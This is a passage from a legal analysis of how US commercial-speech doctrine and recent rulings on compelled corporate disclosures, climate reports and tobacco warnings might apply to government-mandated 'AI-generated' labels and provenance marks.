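| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (August 2024) | Reports on how an online service might harm children | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (September 2024) | Reports on how a platform defines and handles hate speech, disinformation and similar content | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
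| *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (August 2025) | Reports on the prices, costs and profits of drugs with large price rises | Intermediate scrutiny | Survived |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (November 2026) | Reports on a company's direct emissions and those from the energy it buys | Intermediate scrutiny | Likely constitutional |
| *Sanchez*, same ruling | Reports on emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
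| *Sanchez*, same ruling | Reports on the financial risks of climate change | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |

The same three Ninth Circuit judges decided both 2024 cases, after hearing them on the same day in July. *NetChoice* was an appeal over a California requirement that businesses write a report on the risks to children before launching an online service that children were likely to use. Every report had to consider whether the service might expose children to harmful or potentially harmful material, according to *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog.

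The judges held that the reports were non-commercial speech because the law compelled businesses to give opinions on a controversial subject, unconnected with any economic transaction, and made them act as "censors for the State". They rejected California's argument that the First Amendment did not apply because the reports went to the government and not to the public.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), the owner of X, formerly Twitter, challenged a California law on content moderation. The law required social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to tell the state attorney general twice a year whether and how their terms of service defined six categories of content. The categories included hate speech or racism, disinformation or misinformation, and foreign political interference. Companies also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category, what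 they had done about them and how many people had seen them. A company that left out or misrepresented required information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

The trial judge applied Zauderer review and refused to block the law, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit reversed, finding that the reports proposed no transaction, were not advertisements and served no economic motive. The court accepted that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but held that a company's opinions about those terms, and its reasons for them, are not. For example, a platform takes a political position when it says whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation.

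California replied that the law was only a transparency measure. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* quotes the court's response: "transparency into what?" The court gave the example of a law requiring social media companies to disclose their managers' political affiliations. Some customers would consider that information when choosing a platform, but the disclosure would not be commercial speech. A state therefore cannot defend an AI disclosure as commercial speech just by showing that consumers would find it useful.

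*Stolfi* shows what a commercial disclosure looks like. Oregon required drug manufacturers to file a report when a month's supply of a drug cost $100 or more and its price had risen by at least 10 per cent in a year. The report had to include the drug's price history, sales revenue and profit, the manufacturer's costs, and the factors behind the increase. The state published the information, apart from trade secrets. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) argued that the law forced manufacturers to give opinions on a political controversy.

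Koh, writing for the majority, held that the reports contained economic information closely tied to the sale of particular products. Distribution costs mean little outside that sale, whereas people argue about the meaning of hate speech whether or not they use X. Manufacturers could also explain a price increase without expressing a political opinion, and Oregon had told the court that it would accept a short list of reasons, such as supply costs, research costs and investor return.

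Koh also rejected the argument that Oregon's choice of questions forced manufacturers to express the state's views. Readers of a nutrition label understand that the government chose the categories, and a drug company could still publish its own explanation. An AI provider that dislikes the wording of a compulsory label could likewise add its own account of how it made the content, if the law allows it.

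Bea dissented from the part of the ruling that upheld the duty to explain pricing, which he considered non-commercial speech. But he agreed that Oregon could require plain facts, such as a drug's price and how long it had been on the market. Both judges therefore accepted that a state can require companies to disclose basic product facts. A statement that a particular system made an image is closer to those facts than to an explanation of pricing strategy.

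Koh thought it made little sense to ask whether reports to the government were commercial speech. Under the existing tests, a statement about drug prices might face stricter review in an annual filing than in a television advertisement, even though a filing interferes less with what a company tells its customers. She preferred Oregon's approach, which would apply strict scrutiny only if a reporting requirement forced a company to make a political or ideological statement. She did not have to choose between the approaches because Oregon's law satisfied both.

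Her preferred approach would not help a state defend an AI label, because a label goes directly to the public and the usual tests still apply. It might help California defend a smaller part of its AI Transparency Act, the duty to tell the attorney general about a licensee that fails to restore the required marks.

### Why *Sanchez* split the climate reports

*Sanchez* is the most useful of the four cases for AI labelling because the court treated two emissions duties in the same statute differently. Business groups challenged two California laws. Senate Bill 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue report their greenhouse gas emissions in three groups:

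- **Scope 1:** emissions from sources that the company owns or controls.
- **Scope 2:** emissions from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys.
- **Scope 3:** other emissions connected with its business, from sources that it neither owns nor directly controls, such as its suppliers' factories.

Senate Bill 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report every two years on the financial risks that climate change poses to them.

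The majority classified the Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports as commercial speech. According to *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen reasoned that the reports state facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors. She compared them to product warnings. No company had to accept blame for its emissions or endorse California's climate policy. The comparison extends the idea of a transaction beyond product sales, since the person who needs the information may be buying the company's shares.

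Scope 3 reports were different because they describe what other people do. Nguyen considered them too loosely connected with the reporting company's operations and finances to be commercial speech. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that to prepare these reports, a company would have to collect data from its suppliers or rely on estimates such as industry averages. The court also doubted that either method was accurate enough to justify the burden.

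Senate Bill 261 failed for a reason closer to the one in *X Corp.* The bill required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their business plans. The majority treated those predictions as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject.

The choice of test affected how the court treated alternatives to compelled disclosure. The business groups argued that California could estimate emissions itself without forcing companies to speak. The court rejected that argument for Scopes 1 and 2 under intermediate scrutiny, but under strict scrutiny it accepted state estimates as a less burdensome alternative to Scope 3 reporting. Courts would probably treat proposals to replace an AI label with a public detection tool or an education campaign in the same way. Such an alternative could defeat the law under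 strict scrutiny but might not under intermediate scrutiny.

California argued that the Scope 1 and 2 reports would prevent companies from misleading the public about their environmental record, but the court found too little evidence that companies routinely did so. The reporting requirement survived because the state had other substantial interests, including giving investors accurate data.

*Sanchez* decided only whether the business groups should get a preliminary injunction. The US Chamber of Commerce nevertheless called the ruling a First Amendment victory, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). A trial judge must now determine whether the Scope 3 duty can be separated from the rest of Senate Bill 253. If it cannot, California could lose the Scope 1 and 2 reports as well. A legislature that combines a modest AI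 disclosure with an ambitious one takes a similar risk unless it drafts the statute so that each duty can stand alone.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

The Ninth Circuit is now considering how these principles apply to an AI company, xAI, which is challenging California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013. The law requires a developer's summary to cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

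*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that the law covers both free and paid systems released since January 2022. The law has no enforcement provision, so the attorney general would probably rely on California's general law against unfair competition. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their training data summaries without suing.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argued that the law was really an attempt to influence what its models say, because California wanted to expose biased training data. Judge Bernal was not persuaded. His March 2026 order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces at length, points out that the remark about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill. Neither the statute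 nor any legislator had said it.

Bernal classified the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Before relying on a model's answers, for instance, a customer might want to know whether its developer had trained it on certain medical data. Other customers might look for signs of political bias, but he thought they were entitled to do so. He relied on the Ninth Circuit's wider definition of commercial speech and quoted Koh's explanation of it in *Stolfi*.

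Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny even though he was inclined to think the summaries met the conditions for *Zauderer* review. He relied on *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), in which the Supreme Court noted that it had once applied *Central Hudson* to advertising that was not likely to mislead. He thought training-data summaries were even further from the facts of *Zauderer* than that advertising was.

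Under that test, he rejected xAI's suggestion that the summaries would be useless to consumers. But he left open how useful they would be for important decisions, and said that consumer curiosity alone is usually not enough to justify compelling a disclosure. These doubts help explain his remark that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which fell short of the likelihood it had to show.

On appeal, xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a test as lenient as Zauderer review. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that supporters of the law worry that even a ruling that keeps intermediate scrutiny would give companies firmer grounds for challenging other AI disclosures. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief on California's side, thinks the courts will probably favour the state. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026),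 a summary of another brief supporting California, says that AI companies control most of the available information about how they build their systems.

xAI put its case to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November 2026, nine days after *Sanchez*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

*Sanchez* probably helps California because a training-data summary states facts about the developer's own product, much as a Scope 1 report states facts about a company's own operations. xAI could answer that much of the data comes from other people and that the law requires disclosures about their copyrights. But a developer chooses what to train on, whereas a company has no direct control over its suppliers' emissions. This is an inference from *Sanchez*, and the judges in xAI's appeal may see the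 comparison differently.

### The drug-pricing case at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court could change the definition of commercial speech before these disputes end. In February 2026, PhRMA asked it to review the *Stolfi* ruling. The case is now called *PhRMA v. O'Day* because Oregon has a new official in the post. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), Oregon at first chose not to respond. xAI filed a brief on 26 March, and on 30 March the Court told Oregon to answer the petition.

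On 22 June the Court asked for the views of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it. Such a request shows the justices are taking a petition seriously, but it does not mean they have agreed to hear the case. They normally wait for the government's brief before deciding.

xAI's interest in a dispute about drug prices is easy to understand. If the justices limited commercial speech to advertisements and other offers to sell, Bernal's main reason for treating training-data summaries as commercial would disappear. Strict scrutiny would then be much more likely for those summaries, and for marks that AI providers have to place in their output. Labels on advertisements would be safer, because an advertisement is commercial speech even under the narrowest definition. If the Court refuses to hear the case, *Stolfi* will remain binding on federal trial courts in California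 and the other western states.

### Three AI labels under these decisions

No court appears to have applied this line of cases to an AI label, so the conclusions below about how a court would classify each label are inferences. They are firmest for advertisements and weakest for platforms.

#### An advertisement with an AI-made performer

New York's synthetic performer law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, took effect in June 2026. A synthetic performer is a computer-generated figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. A business that produces or creates an advertisement must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer that it actually knows the advertisement contains. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

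The law exempts audio advertisements and advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. It also exempts advertisements for films, television programmes, video games and similar works if the synthetic performer appears in the same way in the work itself. Broadcasters and publishers that merely carry an advertisement are not liable.

A court would almost certainly classify New York's label as commercial speech. A shampoo advertisement proposes a sale, so the state does not need the wider definition that Koh and Bea argued about. This helps New York because the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind federal courts there, though they would bind federal trial courts hearing a challenge to California's law on synthetic performers. The exemption for films and games also means that New York does not require the label on some of the advertisements most closely connected with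 fully protected works.

An advertiser's better argument is that the label gives no information about the product. Zauderer's clients needed to know about legal costs because they might have to pay them. A shopper who learns that the woman in a shampoo advertisement is computer-generated knows no more about the shampoo. Advertisers do not ordinarily have to disclose that a kitchen is a studio set or that an actor is wearing a wig.

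New York can make a good case for requiring disclosure when a synthetic performer appears to demonstrate the product. Viewers of a shampoo advertisement may assume that a real person used the shampoo, but a synthetic woman's shiny hair is not evidence that it works. The law also covers a synthetic pedestrian in the background of a car advertisement, where the case for disclosure is weaker. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, and New York might try to defend the law as a way to protect performers' work. But that aim has little to do with informing buyers, which is the main reason courts give for reviewing commercial disclosures leniently.

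These objections concern whether the label serves the state's interest well enough, not whether the advertisement is commercial speech. New York would find them easier to answer under Zauderer review than under intermediate scrutiny.

#### A provider's mark on its own output

The hidden mark that California requires from AI providers resembles a Scope 1 report. It states facts about the provider's own system, such as its name and version, and doesn't require the provider to express an opinion.

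The comparison is weaker as to who receives the information. Oregon's reports were meant for people and institutions that buy drugs, and the emissions reports for investors. Someone checking a suspicious picture on social media is usually not buying anything from the company that made the image generator. Under the Ninth Circuit's wider definition, a challenger could ask which actual or potential transaction the mark describes.

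California could cite a Ninth Circuit decision upholding a federal rule that required operators of municipal storm sewers to teach the public about water pollution and the dangers of improper waste disposal. The court applied the reasoning of *Zauderer* even though the information was for the general public and did not propose a sale. The state could also point out that the mark tells people who buy or license pictures how the provider's system made those pictures.

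A court would probably treat the mark as commercial speech when a company offers its AI system as a business. Intermediate scrutiny is the most likely test, because the courts in both *Stolfi* and *Sanchez* applied it without deciding whether the more lenient test was available. The answer is less certain for someone who gives a model away. California's training-data law also covers free systems, but xAI challenged it only as it applied to xAI, so Bernal's order does not settle whether a hobbyist's free release is commercial.

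#### A platform's label on a user's post

If the post is an advertisement, the platform's label concerns commercial speech, and the analysis begins much as it does for the synthetic performer. Most posts are not advertisements. Suppose a state requires a platform to label a user's protest video "AI-generated." The platform did not make the video, and the video proposes no sale.

This duty looks more like Scope 3 reporting because the platform has to describe what someone else did. If the file contains no provenance data, the platform must ask the user or rely on a detector that can be wrong. The court in *Sanchez* objected to a similar choice between collecting information from third parties and using estimates. A state that requires platforms to find and label every AI-made post should therefore expect strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit.

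California's rule requires less of large platforms, which do not have to determine how someone made an unmarked file. California could also argue that a platform showing provenance data is passing on a provider's statement rather than making its own. Those arguments make Zauderer review or intermediate scrutiny possible, but a court that focuses on the user's video could still find that the disclosure is not commercial speech.

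Other appeals courts have been more willing to treat platforms' disclosures as commercial. Before *Moody*, the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits applied the commercial-speech tests to Texas and Florida laws that made platforms publish information about content moderation. The Supreme Court later set both rulings aside on other grounds, and the Ninth Circuit declined to follow them in *X Corp.*

The wording of the label could also determine which level of scrutiny applies. A label saying that someone used an image generator makes a factual claim, even if the fact is hard to establish, while calling a video "deceptive" or "harmful to democracy" requires a judgment about its meaning and effect. A law requiring platforms to make such judgments would resemble the reporting requirements in *NetChoice* and *X Corp.*, and the state would probably have to meet strict scrutiny even if the platform had reliable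 provenance data for every file.

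## Whether “AI-generated” is a purely factual and uncontroversial statement

A label that counts as commercial speech does not automatically get Zauderer review. It must also be "purely factual and uncontroversial", a phrase that the Supreme Court used once in *Zauderer* and has not defined. The Sixth Circuit reads the phrase as a description of Ohio's rule on legal costs and not as a legal test. The D.C. and Ninth Circuits treat it as a condition that a disclosure must meet, and judges who apply it often run three questions together:

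- **Is the statement true?** A sentence can be literally accurate and still leave a false impression.
- **Is it fact and not opinion?** A moral judgment can look like a fact, especially if a statute gives it a technical definition.
- **Is it uncontroversial?** A company may have good grounds for objecting to an accurate statement if making it means taking a side in a dispute.

A label can be factual, true or uncontroversial without being all three. "AI-generated" under a genuine photograph is a factual claim, but it is false. "This picture is dishonest" is an opinion, whoever made the picture. "Made by a system trained on artists' work without their permission" may be true and factual, but it would draw the provider into the dispute over consent and copyright.

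### True sentences that mislead

In 2015 Berkeley, California, ordered shops to give cell phone buyers a notice about radiation. The notice told buyers that they "may exceed the federal guidelines" for exposure if they carried a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra, and it referred them to the manual. CTIA, a wireless trade association, sued. In the Ninth Circuit's *CTIA* (2019), two of the three judges refused to block the notice. They found each sentence literally true, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already required manufacturers to put similar information in their manuals.

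Judge Michelle Friedland thought her colleagues had checked the individual sentences but missed their overall message, that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe. That message could mislead customers even though the sentences were true, because the FCC had set its limit about 50 times below the level at which researchers saw effects in laboratory animals, and had said that exceeding the limit did not necessarily make a phone dangerous.

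Her way of reading a notice prevailed four years later in the Ninth Circuit's *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a case about glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. California requires businesses to warn people about chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer". The state listed glyphosate because the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified it as probably carcinogenic. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed, as did regulators in the European Union, Canada, Australia and Japan.

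The majority held that "known" was misleading because it has a complex legal meaning that shoppers would not guess. The last of California's several rewrites dropped "known", reported the Lyon agency's classification, and added that the EPA and other authorities had reached the opposite conclusion. The judges accepted that each sentence might be true but held that the warning still conveyed that glyphosate was unsafe. They also objected to the word "risk". The Lyon agency had identified only a hazard, meaning that glyphosate could cause cancer at some level of exposure, and no regulator had found that it was likely to do so at the levels people encounter. The warning then failed intermediate scrutiny, partly because California could publish its view on its own website.

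A court could use the same reasoning to reject a mandatory "AI-generated" label on a news photograph in which an editor used AI to brighten the sky. Many readers would conclude from the label that the event never happened, even though a state might defend it as literally true of part of the image.

### Where fact turns into judgment

Meat origin labels are a good example of a purely factual disclosure. A 2013 federal rule required wording such as "Born in Canada, Raised and Slaughtered in the United States", and the full D.C. Circuit upheld it in *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014). The meat producers did not dispute the facts, which described characteristics of the product they were selling. They later objected to the word "slaughter". The court acknowledged that the word might carry "a certain innuendo" but did not have to decide, because the rule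 also let retailers use "harvested". An AI labelling law could likewise let companies choose between accurate wordings.

A federal disclosure rule on minerals from central Africa failed the "purely factual and uncontroversial" test. Congress wanted to reduce the money that armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) made from gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten. If a company could not establish that its product was free of minerals that financed those groups, it had to report that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The D.C. Circuit struck down the requirement to use those words in *National Association of Manufacturers v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2015). Judge Raymond Randolph called the phrase a metaphor that conveyed moral responsibility for the war in the DRC, and wrote that it made a company "confess blood on its hands".

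The statute defined "DRC conflict free" in technical terms, but Randolph held that the definition could not save it. Otherwise, a government could write its own definition of "fair trade" and force companies to announce that their products did not qualify. He acknowledged that the line between fact and opinion is often blurred, since many opinions look like facts once the writer deletes "in my opinion".

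Judge Sri Srinivasan noted in dissent that the companies did not object to listing the affected products, and presumably would not have objected to quoting the full statutory definition. He doubted that a shorthand for that definition could make the law unconstitutional, particularly since a company could add that the law required the phrase. The disagreement was therefore about the three-word shorthand, and Congress could have avoided it by choosing a plainer description. "AI-generated" is such a description, since it names a method of production and does not, on its face, blame anyone for using it.

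### What makes a fact controversial

The leading case on "uncontroversial" is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*. It concerned centres that offer pregnancy services and try to dissuade women from having abortions. California required the licensed clinics among them to tell patients that the state offered "free or low-cost access" to services including contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and to give a telephone number. Although the statement was accurate, five of the nine justices held that Zauderer review did not apply to this notice, because it described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The majority thought the notice would also fail intermediate scrutiny, because the law left out most of California's nearly 1,000 community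 clinics.

Few disclosures would count as uncontroversial if every topic people argue about were controversial in this sense. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the Berkeley case in light of *NIFLA*, and the panel reached the same result. It read *NIFLA* as a ruling against a notice that made a clinic contradict its own mission. Phone shops in the Berkeley case did not have to "take sides in a heated political controversy", as Courthouse News quotes Judge William Fletcher.

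The Ninth Circuit also treats a scientific dispute as a controversy. In 2022 it upheld an order blocking California's cancer warning for acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods and drinks, and it followed that decision in the glyphosate case. The companies' dislike of the glyphosate warning would not have been enough, but most of the authorities agreed with them. The dissenting judge and several outside groups warned that large companies could manufacture a scientific dispute to escape a warning. The majority conceded that this worry might have some validity, but saw no sign of a manufactured dispute in this case.

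Randolph was puzzled that the meat labels had counted as uncontroversial when Canada and Mexico were challenging them at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The best explanation is that those countries disputed the labelling rule, while nobody disputed where a particular cow was born. Similarly, people can disagree about whether AI pictures are art, or whether governments should require labels, and still agree that an image generator made a particular advertisement. "AI-generated" should therefore count as both factual and uncontroversial when an image is entirely AI-made.

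An advertiser might object that the label carries a stigma. Srinivasan noted that a high calorie count does too, and sellers still have to print it. But the objection has some force in practice. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are more wary of disclosures that portray a product as harmful, or undercut the company's own message, than of those that explain how a product works. They describe this as a pattern in recent decisions, not a formal rule.

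California's other notice in *NIFLA* shows that a mandatory notice can fail even if it is accurate. Unlicensed centres had to state that they were "not licensed as a medical facility by the State of California", which was factual and hard to call controversial. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether Zauderer review applied, because the notice was unjustified and unduly burdensome even under that test. California had no evidence that women were mistaken about the centres, so the harm was "purely hypothetical". The notice had to appear at the entrance in type of at least 48 points, and in every advertisement in type at least as large as the surrounding text or otherwise made to stand out, sometimes in several languages. The law also covered a centre that offered pregnancy tests but not one that offered non-prescription contraceptives.

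A two-word AI label is a much lighter burden. But a state would face similar problems if it required a paragraph about AI in large type, or applied the rule to one group of advertisers without explaining why it left out others who use the same tools.

### Whether Zauderer review is only for preventing deception

Judges disagree about whether the lenient test applies when a label is true, factual and uncontroversial but the state requires it for some reason other than preventing deception.

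The main argument that "AI-generated" is a purely factual and uncontroversial statement comes from the meat case. The origin labels did not correct any misleading claim, but the D.C. Circuit held that this did not matter and overruled part of its earlier decisions, including one on graphic cigarette warnings. It reasoned that the seller's interest in withholding a fact, which *Zauderer* called "minimal", is just as small when the government's purpose is public health as when it is preventing fraud.

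The court relied on a combination of reasons and did not say that any purpose would be enough. Shoppers wanted the information, the labels could limit the damage from an outbreak of food-borne disease, and Congress had required origin labels on various goods since 1890. AI labels have no such history. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now a Supreme Court justice, voted to uphold the labels but objected to the government's broad claim that informing consumers is a sufficient interest in itself. On that theory, he wrote, a state could make doctors disclose whether they had ever performed an abortion.

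The narrower reading starts from *Zauderer*'s holding, which requires a reasonable relation to "preventing deception of consumers". The Supreme Court has never used the test for anything else. Morgan (2025), in *It's Time for the Supreme Court to Fix the Zauderer Problem*, quotes Judge Janice Rogers Brown's dissent in the meat case to explain why deception should be treated differently. A state may ban a misleading advertisement, so requiring a correction instead is a milder use of a power it already has. It may not ban a truthful advertisement for beef, so it cannot justify a compulsory label as a milder alternative to a ban. Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, wants the Supreme Court to limit *Zauderer* to deceptive advertising or overrule it.

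Brown's argument is the best on that side, but it doesn't fully fit *Zauderer*. The majority in the meat case observed that the Supreme Court never found Philip Zauderer's advertisement misleading enough for Ohio to ban.

Most appeals courts that have faced the issue favour the wider reading. The First, Second, Ninth and D.C. Circuits have applied the test to other purposes, while challengers cite decisions from the Third and Seventh Circuits for the narrower view. Several Ninth Circuit judges disagree with their court's position. CTIA asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter in the Berkeley case, but the justices declined in December 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *CTIA* (2019).

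The D.C. Circuit adds its own restriction. In the minerals case, Randolph's main ground was that *Zauderer* covers only voluntary advertising and product labels at the point of sale, not reports on a company's website. Srinivasan objected that no other court had drawn this line and found it odd that a yearly report should face a stricter test than the same words printed on every package. Under Randolph's rule, a hidden mark in an AI provider's output would probably not qualify for the lenient test. That could matter if a federal agency ever required such marks, since companies often challenge federal rules in the D.C. Circuit.

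The dispute makes little difference for an AI-made picture of a hotel room, because the state can say it is preventing deception. It matters more for a label on an obvious cartoon, or for a provider's mark, since supplying an image generator does not in itself mislead anyone. If the narrower reading prevails, a state defending those labels would need to satisfy intermediate scrutiny.

### Content that is only partly AI-made

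The example so far has been an image made entirely by AI. Much of what people publish mixes human and AI work, and a label that is accurate for one mixture can be false for another.

#### A retouched photograph

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran into this problem with a voluntary label. In May 2024 it began marking posts "Made with AI" when it detected industry-standard signals in a file or when the user disclosed the use of AI. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had slightly corrected with AI tools. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the notice into the post's menu for content only edited with AI, and kept a visible label on AI-generated content.

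No law had required those labels, so they raised no First Amendment issue. If a state had required "Made with AI" on a photograph edited only to remove a dust spot, the photographer could have argued that the label was false or at least misleading. "AI info" makes almost no factual claim, so a state could easily defend it as accurate but would have more trouble showing that it informs anyone.

#### A translated article

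Suppose a journalist writes an article in Spanish and uses AI to translate it into English. "AI-generated" would be literally accurate because the software chose every English word. But readers would probably infer that no journalist had reported the story, and the glyphosate ruling suggests that literal accuracy would not be enough to uphold the label. "Translated from Spanish with AI" would disclose the use of AI without creating that false impression. Existing laws partly avoid the problem because California's hidden mark does not apply to text and New York exempts advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's words.

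#### A film with one generated background

An actor walks through a real village, and AI supplies the mountains behind it for ten seconds of a two-hour film. "AI-generated" is plainly wrong as a description of the film. "Contains AI-generated images" is true, but it would be equally true of a film with no human actors or real locations. (A film is also fully protected expression, so Zauderer review would probably be unavailable for a label inside it. The wording would matter more for a poster or trailer.)

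The history of the meat labels suggests a way to label works made partly with AI. Under the original rule, meat from an animal born in Canada and slaughtered in the United States could carry the words "Product of the United States and Canada". After the WTO found that rule too imprecise, the Department of Agriculture required a separate statement about each stage of production. An AI label could likewise describe each part of a work separately, as in "Filmed with actors; one background generated with AI". Such a label is harder to attack as misleading, but it is longer and costs more to prepare. Meat packers complained that the new rule stopped them from using a simple label for animals of different origins that they processed on the same day. A film studio would have to track which tools its artists used in each shot.

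#### A genuine recording that a detector flags

If a bystander films a police officer hitting a man and a platform's software wrongly classifies the video as AI-made, a law requiring the platform to label it "AI-generated" would compel a false statement about real evidence. The label's falsity would be enough to rule out the lenient test for purely factual and uncontroversial statements.

The state might require more careful wording, such as "Our software classified this video as probably AI-generated". That would be accurate, but it would closely resemble California's last glyphosate warning, which correctly reported one agency's classification and failed in court because of its overall message. A platform with good evidence that the video was real would object on much the same grounds as the farmers did. A legislature can avoid most of these cases by requiring a label only from someone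 who knows that AI made the content, as New York does for synthetic performers, but more AI-made content will then go unlabelled.

### Four possible wordings

| Wording | What it asserts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | An AI system made the content | False or misleading if people made most of it |
| "Altered with AI" | Someone used AI to change existing content | Covers trivial changes as well as important ones |
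| "Manipulated" | Someone changed the content, perhaps dishonestly | Suggests wrongdoing |
| "May be misleading" | The audience might form a false belief | Requires a judgment about meaning and effect |

"Altered with AI" would have been a more accurate label than "Made with AI" for the photographers' pictures on Meta's platforms. But it could still lead viewers to suspect a bigger change than the removal of a dust spot. A legislature can deal with this by exempting minor edits, as California does for cropping and colour adjustments, or by requiring the label to name the alteration (e.g. "background replaced with AI").

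The word "manipulated" begins to shift a label from fact to judgment because, although photo editors use it neutrally, in ordinary speech it often accuses someone of dishonesty. A state could define it in the statute as "changed by means of AI", but the D.C. Circuit rejected that solution for "conflict free", and few people who see a label will look up the definition. Srinivasan's dissent supports letting the speaker add an explanation, which would be a partial remedy. Requiring "altered" instead would be simpler and would convey the same fact without the accusation.

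"May be misleading" is the hardest of the four to defend as purely factual. Whether a picture misleads depends on its caption, its setting and what the audience already knows, and the label would force advertisers to criticise their own advertisements. The word "may" does not solve the problem. It also appeared in Berkeley's notice, but that notice concerned whether a phone would exceed the FCC's numerical limit, and no agency has set such a limit for pictures. The wording would also do little for the state, which can ban misleading advertisements without it. The label would matter mainly for advertisements that are not misleading.

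## What the tobacco warning cases allow

A labelling law can set a label's size and position or require a picture, as well as prescribe wording. US courts have examined such design requirements most closely in disputes over cigarettes. A state defending an AI label is likely to cite these cases, because two words on a synthetic photograph look like a modest demand compared with requiring a warning on half of a cigarette pack.

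### From one sentence to half the pack

Congress first required a health warning on cigarette packs in 1965, with the wording "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It made the wording firmer in 1969, and in 1984 it replaced the single warning with four, on subjects such as lung cancer, pregnancy and carbon monoxide. American packs still carry those four warnings. Manufacturers usually print them on the side, where they take up about 5 per cent of the surface, according to Judge Jerry Smith's 2024 Fifth Circuit opinion in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*.

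By 2009 Congress had concluded that the warnings and other limits on tobacco marketing were not doing enough to stop adolescents from smoking. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act set out nine new warnings, including "Cigarettes are addictive" and "Smoking can kill you". It also required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to add colour pictures showing the health effects of smoking. Each warning, with its picture, must fill the top half of the front and back of the pack and at least 20 per cent of any advertisement. Companies have 15 months to comply after the FDA issues the regulations.

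No cigarette pack sold in the United States has yet had to carry a pictorial health warning. Tobacco companies challenged the Tobacco Control Act, then the FDA's first set of pictures in 2011, and then a second set in 2020.

### Three rulings on the pictures

| Ruling | Test | View of pictures and emotion | Evidence that mattered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Discount Tobacco* (Sixth Circuit, 2012) | Zauderer review | A picture can be factual even if it upsets people | The industry's history of deception | The act's picture requirement survived |
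| *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (D.C. Circuit, 2012) | Intermediate scrutiny | Pictures meant to provoke emotion are not purely factual | Lack of proof that the pictures would reduce smoking | The 2011 rule failed |
| *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (Fifth Circuit, 2024) | Zauderer review | Emotion is irrelevant, and the text fixes the picture's meaning | Medical findings, and signs that people overlook text-only warnings | The 2020 rule survived |

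The companies in *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States* sued before the FDA had issued any pictures, so they had to argue that no picture could convey the risks of smoking accurately. Judges Jane Stranch and Michael Barrett rejected that argument, as the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Issues Its Long Awaited Opinion on Free Speech Challenge* reports. The judges gave examples of pictures that would be factual, such as a smoker's lungs beside a non-smoker's, or a doctor looking at an X-ray of a cancerous lung. They also pointed to the drawing in Philip Zauderer's advertisement, which the Supreme Court had accepted as accurate. The third judge, Clay, wrote the lead opinion on other parts of the case but dissented on using images as warnings, according to Tushnet's *Sixth Circuit upholds many tobacco regulations, strikes down ban on color* (2012).

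The majority also held that facts can upset people and "even overwhelm reason" without becoming opinions. The warnings were reasonably related to preventing deception because the companies had spent decades using false advertising and misleading research to deny that tobacco was dangerous or addictive.

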